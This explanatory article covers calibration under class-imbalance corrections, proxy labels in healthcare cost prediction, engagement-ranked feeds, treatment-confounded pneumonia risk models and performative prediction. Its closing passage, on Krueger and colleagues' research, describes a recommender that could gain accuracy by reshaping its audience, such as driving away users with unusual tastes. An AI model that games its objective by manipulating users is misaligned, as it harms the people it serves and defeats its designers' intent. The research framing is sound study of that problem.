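More flexible models don't always follow the formula. In intensive-care data where 4.6% of the records preceded a death within 48 hours, the formula gives an intercept of −3.03. With a model that combines many decision trees, Andersen and colleagues measured −3.16 after undersampling but only −0.91 after oversampling. A likely reason is that such a model can fit a record almost perfectly whether it appears once or twenty times, so copies make little difference.

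Researchers disagree somewhat about whether rebalancing can improve the ranking of patients. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated patients under 18 sets of conditions and tested six learning algorithms. Rebalancing again generally led to overestimated risks. But when only 2% of patients had the condition, every correction improved the ranking for support vector machines and random forests, while most made it worse or left it unchanged for the other four algorithms. Andersen and colleagues found one clear improvement, in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but it also raised the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.016 to 0.118.

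Shifting the scores back afterwards corrects much of the error. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the shift brought the calibration intercept close to zero in nearly all cases. It can't correct excessive spread in the scores, which SMOTE in particular tended to produce. As the researchers point out, rebalancing and then recalibrating is only worth the effort if rebalancing improves the ranking.

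Maximum likelihood minimises log loss, and it favours the majority only when somebody applies a 50% cut-off to the predicted probabilities. The belief that rare outcomes need a correction persists partly because people confuse log loss with accuracy. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, a study of Colombian health data, makes this mistake when it states that maximum likelihood aims to minimise classification error and therefore favours the majority. By contrast, the developers of *IHIT-BED*, a model that detects bacterial infections of the blood in emergency patients, left their data unbalanced at 6.56% positive cases, citing the risk of miscalibration.

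### Focal loss

Another popular remedy for rare classes is focal loss, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2017 for finding objects in photographs. Most of a photograph is background, and the many easy background regions can swamp the few that contain an object. Focal loss shrinks the penalty on examples that the model already classifies with confidence. If the model gave probability p to what turned out to be true, the loss is

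−(1 − p)^γ · log p

where γ is often 2, and γ = 0 gives back ordinary log loss. The true probability is not the optimum here either. For γ = 2 and two classes, the best score for a true risk of 1% is about 15%, for 10% it is about 31%, and for 90% it is about 69%. Class weights push all scores in one direction, whereas focal loss pulls them towards 50%. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the group above a cut-off of 50%, so focal loss does not by itself make the optimal classifier more willing to flag a rare disease.

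### Weights in training or weights afterwards

A designer who has settled on a ratio of 99 to 1 can build it into the training loss, or train on ordinary log loss and put the resulting probabilities through the formula. Both methods have the same optimum. Autor and colleagues tested whether the choice between them is only a matter of convenience.

They trained neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and objects in CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. In each experiment, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. They trained five models with the weights and five without, then applied the formula to the outputs of the second group. They compared the two groups by their weighted loss on test images, which is the quantity that weighted training tries to minimise. The figures are averages over the five runs.

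| Class with the extra weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

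Applying the weights after training did better on average than using them during training in every experiment. In all the experiments except infiltration, the worst run with weights applied afterwards beat the best run with weights in training. The effect on decisions was smaller. On a score for correct classifications that uses the same weights, the result for pneumonia improved from 0.292 to 0.309, while the results for cardiomegaly and infiltration didn't change.

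For each run, Autor and colleagues used the test images to pick the best result from any point in training. This makes both methods look better than they are, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between them, since for pneumonia the unweighted models were ahead throughout training in every run. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated their study in November 2025 as a working paper, without peer review.

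This result concerns excess risk. Both methods have the same optimum, but training with weights stopped further from it than training without them.

### Why training with weights might fall short

Autor and colleagues, who are economists, explain the result in terms of incentives. They divide a classifier's training into learning how patients differ and choosing a score based on what was learned. They stress that this is an "as if" description, because a network need not work in two steps. The weights give the correct incentive for choosing, since they lead to the right decisions at a cut-off of 50%, but they can weaken the incentive to learn.

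Suppose a model gives everyone in some group a risk of 50%, but half of them have a risk of 30% and the other half 70%. Learning to tell the halves apart lowers the ordinary log loss by 0.082. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled to keep the same total, it lowers the loss by only 0.003. The optimal weighted score is 99% for the undivided group, and 97.7% and 99.6% for the two halves, so telling them apart hardly changes what the model should report. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is very small here.

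When risks are low, weighting reduces the incentive to learn by much less. In the screening example, distinguishing the 5.5% group from the 0.5% group lowers the ordinary loss by 0.0064 and the weighted loss, on the same scale, by 0.0050. Autor and colleagues note that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme, and that weighting might therefore help where the first steps of learning are easy. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so most patients presumably had very low risks. It is hard to say how much of the pneumonia result the weaker incentive explains.

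A more ordinary statistical explanation is also possible. A weight of 99 gives the 0.3% of images that show pneumonia nearly a quarter of the total weight, so chance features of a few X-rays can strongly influence the model. Ordinary log loss spreads the weight evenly across the sample. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, the textbook result that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They object that this would predict an advantage for unweighted models even without the formula, whereas the raw scores of these models did worse than weighted training. This objection isn't decisive, because raw scores estimate the true probabilities, and one would expect them to do badly on a weighted loss whichever explanation is correct.

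Earlier work on problems with two classes found less difference between the methods. According to Autor and colleagues, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded from a 2022 comparison that including costs in the final decision matters more than whether they enter during training or afterwards. Autor and colleagues, whose own experiments all involved several classes, think the disadvantage of weighted training may grow with the number of classes.

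### When weighting makes sense

Some uses of a score depend only on how it ranks patients. A clinic that can offer 200 scans a week and gives them to the people with the highest scores doesn't need to know anyone's risk. The weighted score always rises with the true risk, so at the optimum the same 200 people get a scan with or without weights. The designer can choose whichever training method ranks patients better in tests, and for some algorithms this may be the weighted one.

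Errors have to be weighted by cost during training if the model doesn't produce a probability, as with support vector machines. When a disease is rare, an unweighted support vector machine may learn to classify everyone as healthy, and it has no probability cut-off to lower. This could be why support vector machines benefited from every correction in the simulations by Carriero and colleagues.

Weights can also help a model that is too simple to match the true risks everywhere. Suppose risk rises with age along a curve, but the model can only fit a straight line. Unweighted training will fit the line where most of the data are, among people at very low risk. If all the decisions concern people with a risk near 10%, a designer may prefer weights that make the line fit better there, even if it fits worse elsewhere. The two methods then no longer share an optimum, because the best line depends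 on the weights.

Finally, undersampling saves computing time. The blood-sugar data used by Andersen and colleagues contain 3.7 million readings, of which 1.85% are low, so a balanced version would have about 135,000. Someone who trains on the smaller set can convert the scores back with the formula, since the ratio of discarded to retained readings is known. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction of this kind, after finding that uncorrected probabilities from balanced data were very poorly calibrated in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial.

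## Health-care programmes: spending as a stand-in for need

The screening example assumed that the training records show who is ill. Often designers have no record of the quantity that matters, so they train on a substitute they do have, called a proxy label. With a proper loss and unlimited data, training then leads to the best possible prediction of the proxy, which may be a poor prediction of the quantity that matters.

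The most closely studied case comes from American programmes for patients with complex illnesses. These programmes offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to bring conditions such as diabetes under control before they become emergencies. They are expensive, and hospitals and insurers rely on algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study doesn't name the product, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor et al., 2023) identifies it as Optum's Impact Pro.

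The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It then predicts how much the patient's care will cost the following year. The hospital in the study used this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

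### Equal scores, unequal illness

Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders have to guess how they work, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the label. They also had the hospital's health records, with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, so they could compare each score with the patient's actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. Their main sample was 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

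At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

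To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions in the coming year, which no algorithm can know in advance. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a better algorithm would probably not reach it.

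Obermeyer and colleagues then checked the scores against costs and found that Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the algorithm slightly underestimated what Black patients would cost. Anyone who tested it against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have concluded that it was fair, even if they tested it separately by race.

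Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as poor transport, childcare and work commitments, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

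### Why an accurate cost prediction understates need

Let N be a patient's need, measured in chronic conditions, and let A be access, measured in dollars spent per condition. Spending is then Y = N × A. Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean:

f*(x) = E[N · A | X = x]

Suppose the inputs reveal a patient's access, for example through last year's bills. Access is then a known number a(x), and

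f*(x) = a(x) · E[N | X = x]

The optimal prediction is expected need multiplied by access. Suppose care costs $2,000 per condition for one group of patients and $1,500 for another, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, first group | Predicted cost, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
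| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

Patients in the first group need 4 conditions to enter the programme, while those in the second need 6 (8,000 / 1,500 = 5.3, rounded up). Every prediction in the table is exactly right, so neither more data nor a larger model would change who gets in.

A model that predicted costs less accurately would treat these patients more equally. Suppose that the groups are equally large and equally ill, and that the model's only input is the number of conditions. Its best prediction is then $1,750 per condition for both groups, and everyone with 5 or more conditions gets into the programme. For a patient with 5 conditions it predicts $8,750, which is $1,250 too low for the first group and $1,250 too high for the second. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would report these errors as a bias, and correcting them would bring back the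 unequal admissions.

Errors in a label cause this problem when they follow a pattern in the inputs, and a better model will reproduce more of the pattern. Random billing errors would average out, because errors that the inputs can't predict don't change the conditional mean. And if all patients cost $1,500 per condition, ranking them by cost would be the same as ranking them by need.

This is also a reason to be careful about adding inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care programmes and discusses which inputs to give a model trained on a proxy. Its argument also applies to arrests as a proxy for crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are more likely than people elsewhere to be arrested for the same behaviour. Adding address as an input then improves the model's predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions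 of crime.

Nobody has a record of each patient's access to care, so a designer can't divide each predicted cost by it, although that correction would work in principle. A user can undo a class weight of 99 in a similar way because the designer chose the weight and its value is known.

### Training on a different label

The alternative is to predict something closer to need. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, again excluding race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among those held back from training.

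| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasize how similar the models are on the first three measures, while the Black share nearly doubles. But the differences on those three measures are not negligible. The group selected by the model trained on chronic conditions had 41% more illness than the cost model's group, and about a quarter less in costs.

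Whether that is a good exchange depends on the programme's purpose. Part of the purpose is to save money, and the developer can argue in its defence that expensive patients may offer the largest savings. Cost was also the industry's standard target, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes don't reduce every kind of spending. They work mainly by preventing acute crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So even an insurer who cares only about money has a reason to prefer avoidable costs as the label. In its own sales document, which Wang and colleagues quote, Optum offered to determine which individuals "are in need of specialized intervention programs".

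The developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and also found a bias: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable.

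This may be too optimistic as a general rule, because a better label has to exist first. Every insurance claim includes costs, but health has many dimensions and no single measure. Even the number of chronic conditions is a proxy. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count probably misses more illness among people with poor access to care. If so, the true disparity is larger than the measured one, and a model trained on the count would still underestimate some patients' needs.

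According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher of science Eran Tal makes the broader objection that doctors and designers often mean different things by the quantity a model predicts, and that better data or a better model alone can't resolve this. Tal thinks designers also need to change how they evaluate accuracy and report it to decision-makers.

### Compared with the doctors

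An imperfect proxy can still be useful if it leads to better decisions than the alternative, which is often human judgement. Wang and colleagues, who criticise such systems, acknowledge that human decisions are noisy, expensive and biased. Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the hospital study, presented it in a talk alongside research on medical testing. He argued that doctors order both too many and too few tests and that algorithms can detect things that people miss.

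Doctors and administrators had enrolled 1.3% of the hospital sample in the programme. For a rough comparison, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways to fill the same number of places.

| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
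| Sickest by prediction among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Choosing patients by predicted cost would have reached people with 4.7% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for actual enrolment, though slightly fewer of them would have been Black. Choosing by predicted health would have raised the figure to 7.6%. Switching the label from cost to health would therefore have increased the share of illness reached by more than replacing the actual decisions with cost predictions.

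The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. They were already working from the algorithm's scores, and enrolment also depended on where patients lived and which practice they attended. A doctor may have passed over a very sick patient who had little to gain from the programme, and a count of conditions would make this look like a mistake.

A health system could decide whom to help by using doctors' judgement, by using predictions about individuals, or by directing help to whole clinics or neighbourhoods with poor average health. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compared the last two approaches in a mathematical model. Individual predictions did better only when inequality between the clinics or neighbourhoods was low and the budget was high.

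### Practice since 2019

The study had a large influence on research. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) describes a field that has moved from documenting disparities to debating how to define and measure fairness, and credits Obermeyer and colleagues with showing that training data can themselves be a source of bias. The developers of AEquity, a new tool for choosing a label, tested it on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025), they report that it can identify the least biased of the three from about 1,000 patient records. Someone still has to supply the candidate labels, so AEquity can't help a hospital that has recorded only costs.

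Whether the products themselves changed is harder to establish. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the new label in a future version of the algorithm. In 2023, Wang and colleagues still listed Impact Pro among the tools in use, with health-care costs as its target, but they relied on the 2019 study, so the label may have changed by then. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there was still no agreed quantitative method for testing whether a model already in use would worsen disparities.

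### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that the problem extends well beyond care programmes. An algorithm trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce a racial bias and spread it to everyone the algorithm serves. They consider this kind of bias distinct from others and harder to detect. If a model did badly on Black patients because it was trained on data from too few of them, comparing its predictions with the hospital's cost figures would reveal the errors. When the cost figures are themselves the source of the bias, the same comparison may not reveal it.

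Obermeyer and colleagues list other likely cases. Hiring algorithms learn from supervisors' ratings, which may reflect prejudice, and crime statistics depend on where the police look for crime. Labels can also be outcomes that treatment has already changed, as with pneumonia patients in hospital, or people's judgements of quality, as with chat assistants.

For a wider survey, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, and found 47 possible examples of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person. They analysed eight of these in detail. Besides Impact Pro, the eight include:

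| System | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used by courts | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Risk that a child is being mistreated | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years |
| Navigate, used by colleges | Risk that a student will drop out | Varies, e.g. enrolment until the next autumn |
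| Upstart, a lending platform | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of a mismatch between the two columns in all eight systems. They rate the evidence as concrete for COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Impact Pro, and as partial or circumstantial for the other five, partly because the developers disclose little. Because of this mismatch and six other flaws, they propose treating such systems as illegitimate until their developers justify them.

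The survey shows that proxies are common in important decisions, but not how much harm they do. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their severity and reach, and almost any label differs somewhat from what its user cares about. To find out whether the difference matters, someone has to measure the intended quantity separately, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health records.

Another of the seven flaws applies to care programmes even if the label measures need perfectly. Hospitals use need as a proxy for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But a patient with advanced disease may gain less from a nurse's visits than one who is just becoming ill.

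### Clicks and what people say they want

Social media companies face a similar problem when they decide which posts to show first. They want to know which posts a user values, but they can only record engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement.

Suppose a user replies to 30% of the posts that insult her political opponents and to 5% of her friends' holiday photos, but would rather see the photos. A model that perfectly predicts her replies will put the insults at the top of her feed.

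*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something like this happens. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for each user. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed each person both sets in random order, without saying which was which, and asked about every post, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

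The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 each). They also left readers with a worse opinion of that side. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's choices to make people happier and less angry, since platforms want users to return. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) independently found that the platform amplified emotionally charged and toxic posts too.

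This evidence is less complete than the hospital evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the cost predictions were accurate, which left the label as the explanation. Milli and colleagues saw only the resulting feeds, so some of the mismatch could come from poor predictions of engagement.

The right label is also less clear for Twitter's feed than for the health-care programmes. A patient has a chronic condition whether or not a hospital bills for it, but it is harder to say what a user wants when her clicks and her survey answers disagree. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, and a defender of the algorithm could argue that behaviour is a better guide to what people want than their answers to a survey. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected posts by users' stated preferences, the feeds became less angry,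 partisan and hostile, but may also have shown more posts that agreed with the user's own views.

More recent work on X compares feeds with the values people hold. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) classified the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and examined which ones the ranking amplified. As the title indicates, they trace the mismatch to engagement itself.

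## Pneumonia triage: accurate predictions that depend on the treatment already given

Death is a better label for the danger of a disease than health-care spending was for a patient's need, since hospitals record deaths reliably and doctors want to prevent them. But whether a patient dies also depends on treatment, so a model trained on deaths predicts the combined effect of the disease and the care that past patients received.

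*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how accurate predictions that depended on the treatment already given could have sent the wrong pneumonia patients home. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict, before admission, a pneumonia patient's probability of death. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Outpatient treatment would save money and also protect low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

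The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate method that produces rules people can read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

The rule accurately described the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission might have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

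The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to remove it, such as training without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could check them for similar patterns. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

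Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Although readable, it was slightly more accurate on these data (AUC 0.857) than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). The asthma effect appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive care explains these results too, but they would want to investigate before editing the model. Reading a model helps most when a pattern contradicts medical knowledge, as with asthma. If good care had only made a dangerous condition look average, a doctor reading the model could easily have missed the problem.

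### Risk under past care and risk under the care being decided

Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and let T be the treatment. Under log loss or squared error, the optimal prediction for a patient with characteristics x is the share of such patients who died, which is an average over the treatments they received:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₜ P(T = t | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, T = t)

The factor P(T = t | x) describes how doctors treated patients in the past. Triage means choosing T, so it requires a different quantity, P(Yₜ = 1 | x), where Yₜ is the outcome if the patient receives treatment t.

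Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients would die with ordinary care. In the past, all asthma patients received intensive care and nobody else did.

| Patients | Past care | Optimal prediction | Risk with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 5% | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 10% | 10% |

The optimal model is perfectly calibrated and ranks asthma patients as the safest. If a hospital used this ranking to move 1,000 of them to ordinary care, deaths among them would rise from 50 to 200.

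More records would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Adding treatment as an input wouldn't help, because no asthma patient in these records had ordinary care, so a model can't learn the 20% figure from them. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical.

Whether the 5% is a mistake depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model correct for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The repair is to delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it would give asthma patients in the example the same 10% as everyone else, which is still half their risk with ordinary care. An expert who wanted to get closer would have to supply a number that isn't in the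 data.

### When a model stays accurate and patients do worse

If a hospital had acted on the asthma model's predictions, the model's error would have shown up in the records, but only after patients had died. The model predicted a 5% death rate, and the actual rate would have been 20%. In other cases, the harm a model causes makes its predictions look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care.

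A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients to relieve their symptoms. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model on past patients to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefit.

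Suppose, for example, that the two groups are equally large. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, all treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
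| After, only slow-growing treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Survival in the second group has halved, but the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors begin to use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse.

They prove when this happens in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, and doctors who previously treated either everyone or nobody now treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. Treatment then changes for only one of the two groups, and the AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart. If the treatment never hurts anyone and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC can't fall. The model is also harmful if everyone used to receive the treatment and the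 group that loses it would have benefited. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so a model that was very accurate on old records can still be harmful.

In this setting, anyone who knows the old and new policies can work out what a change in AUC means:

| Patients treated now | Patients treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
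| Good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The last row applies when doctors start giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, the high-risk group has fewer heart attacks and becomes harder to tell apart from everyone else. The AUC falls because the model's predictions led to effective treatment, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

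Calibration is more sensitive to the change, since the radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But calibration doesn't distinguish harm from benefit, because a model that improves care must lose its calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed treatment only where the treatment has no effect.

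Updating models on recent patients, as is commonly advised, could make matters worse. A radiotherapy model retrained on the new records would predict 60% and 20%. The centre would continue to withhold treatment from the same patients, and the predictions would now also be calibrated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that hospitals should test how using a model affects patients, ideally in a cluster randomised trial. In such a trial, researchers give the model to some randomly chosen groups of clinicians and not to others, then compare how their patients fare. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is weaker, because other things may have changed at the same time.

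It is unknown how often such harm occurs. The study used no patient data. In its simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. Its proofs don't cover past treatment policies that varied between patients, as in the asthma case. As a real practice of this type, the researchers cite the use of prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They don't show that these scores have done harm.

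### Predictions that change the outcome

Predictions also affect outcomes outside medicine. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and extends the theory of risk minimisation to cover them.

Ordinary theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so let D(θ) be the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

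PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Models that meet these two conditions can make very different predictions.

Suppose the bank predicts a default probability p for a group of similar applicants and sets their interest rate accordingly. Their actual default rate is then q = 0.1 + 0.5p. The expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term is the variance of the outcome, and the second is the error added by predicting p when the actual rate is q.

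| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Unpredictability | Cost of incorrect probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

If the bank starts with a prediction of 10% and keeps retraining, its predictions rise to 15%, then 17.5%, and eventually settle at the stable point of 20%, where prediction and outcome agree. The optimal prediction is 0%. This is ten percentage points too low, but it keeps interest rates down, so fewer people default and the outcome becomes easier to predict.

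These borrowers would be better off with the optimal prediction, but a riskier group would not. If their default rate is 0.4 + 0.5p, the stable prediction is 80%, again with an expected error of 0.16. The optimal prediction is 100%, which raises the actual default rate to 90% and lowers the expected error to 0.10.

Squared error is a strictly proper loss, but it doesn't guarantee honest probabilities when the prediction affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that this problem is general, since under fairly mild assumptions the prediction with the best expected score almost never matches the outcome it brings about.

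Perdomo and colleagues prove that if changing the model changes the data only slightly and the loss is well behaved, retraining converges to a stable point, and stable and optimal models are close together. Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. Suppose the hospital in the asthma example gives intensive care to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. The first model predicts 5% for asthma patients, so they receive ordinary care and 20% of them die. The retrained model predicts 20%, so asthma patients get intensive care again and 5% die. The next model predicts 5%, and the cycle repeats.

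The radiotherapy model has the opposite problem, because it settles immediately on a harmful policy. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a 2023 overview, compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected there give no reason to change the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model's performative risk is arbitrarily far above the optimum. But finding the optimum is usually much harder than finding a stable point, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, because it requires knowing how the world would respond to models that nobody has used. For triage, even the optimum may be the wrong goal, since performative risk measures prediction errors rather than deaths.

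### Training that rewards easier future inputs

Retraining on past records leads the bank towards a prediction of 20%. If it instead tried different predictions on real applicants and kept the one with the smallest error, it would reach 0%. So the outcome can depend on the training method even when the loss function stays the same.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, with recommender systems in mind. A system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its current users' clicks, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. For example, it might drive away users with unusual tastes. The designer wants only the first kind of improvement, but training for accuracy rewards both.

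In a minimal test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The intended answer is zero for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but reduces the error later.

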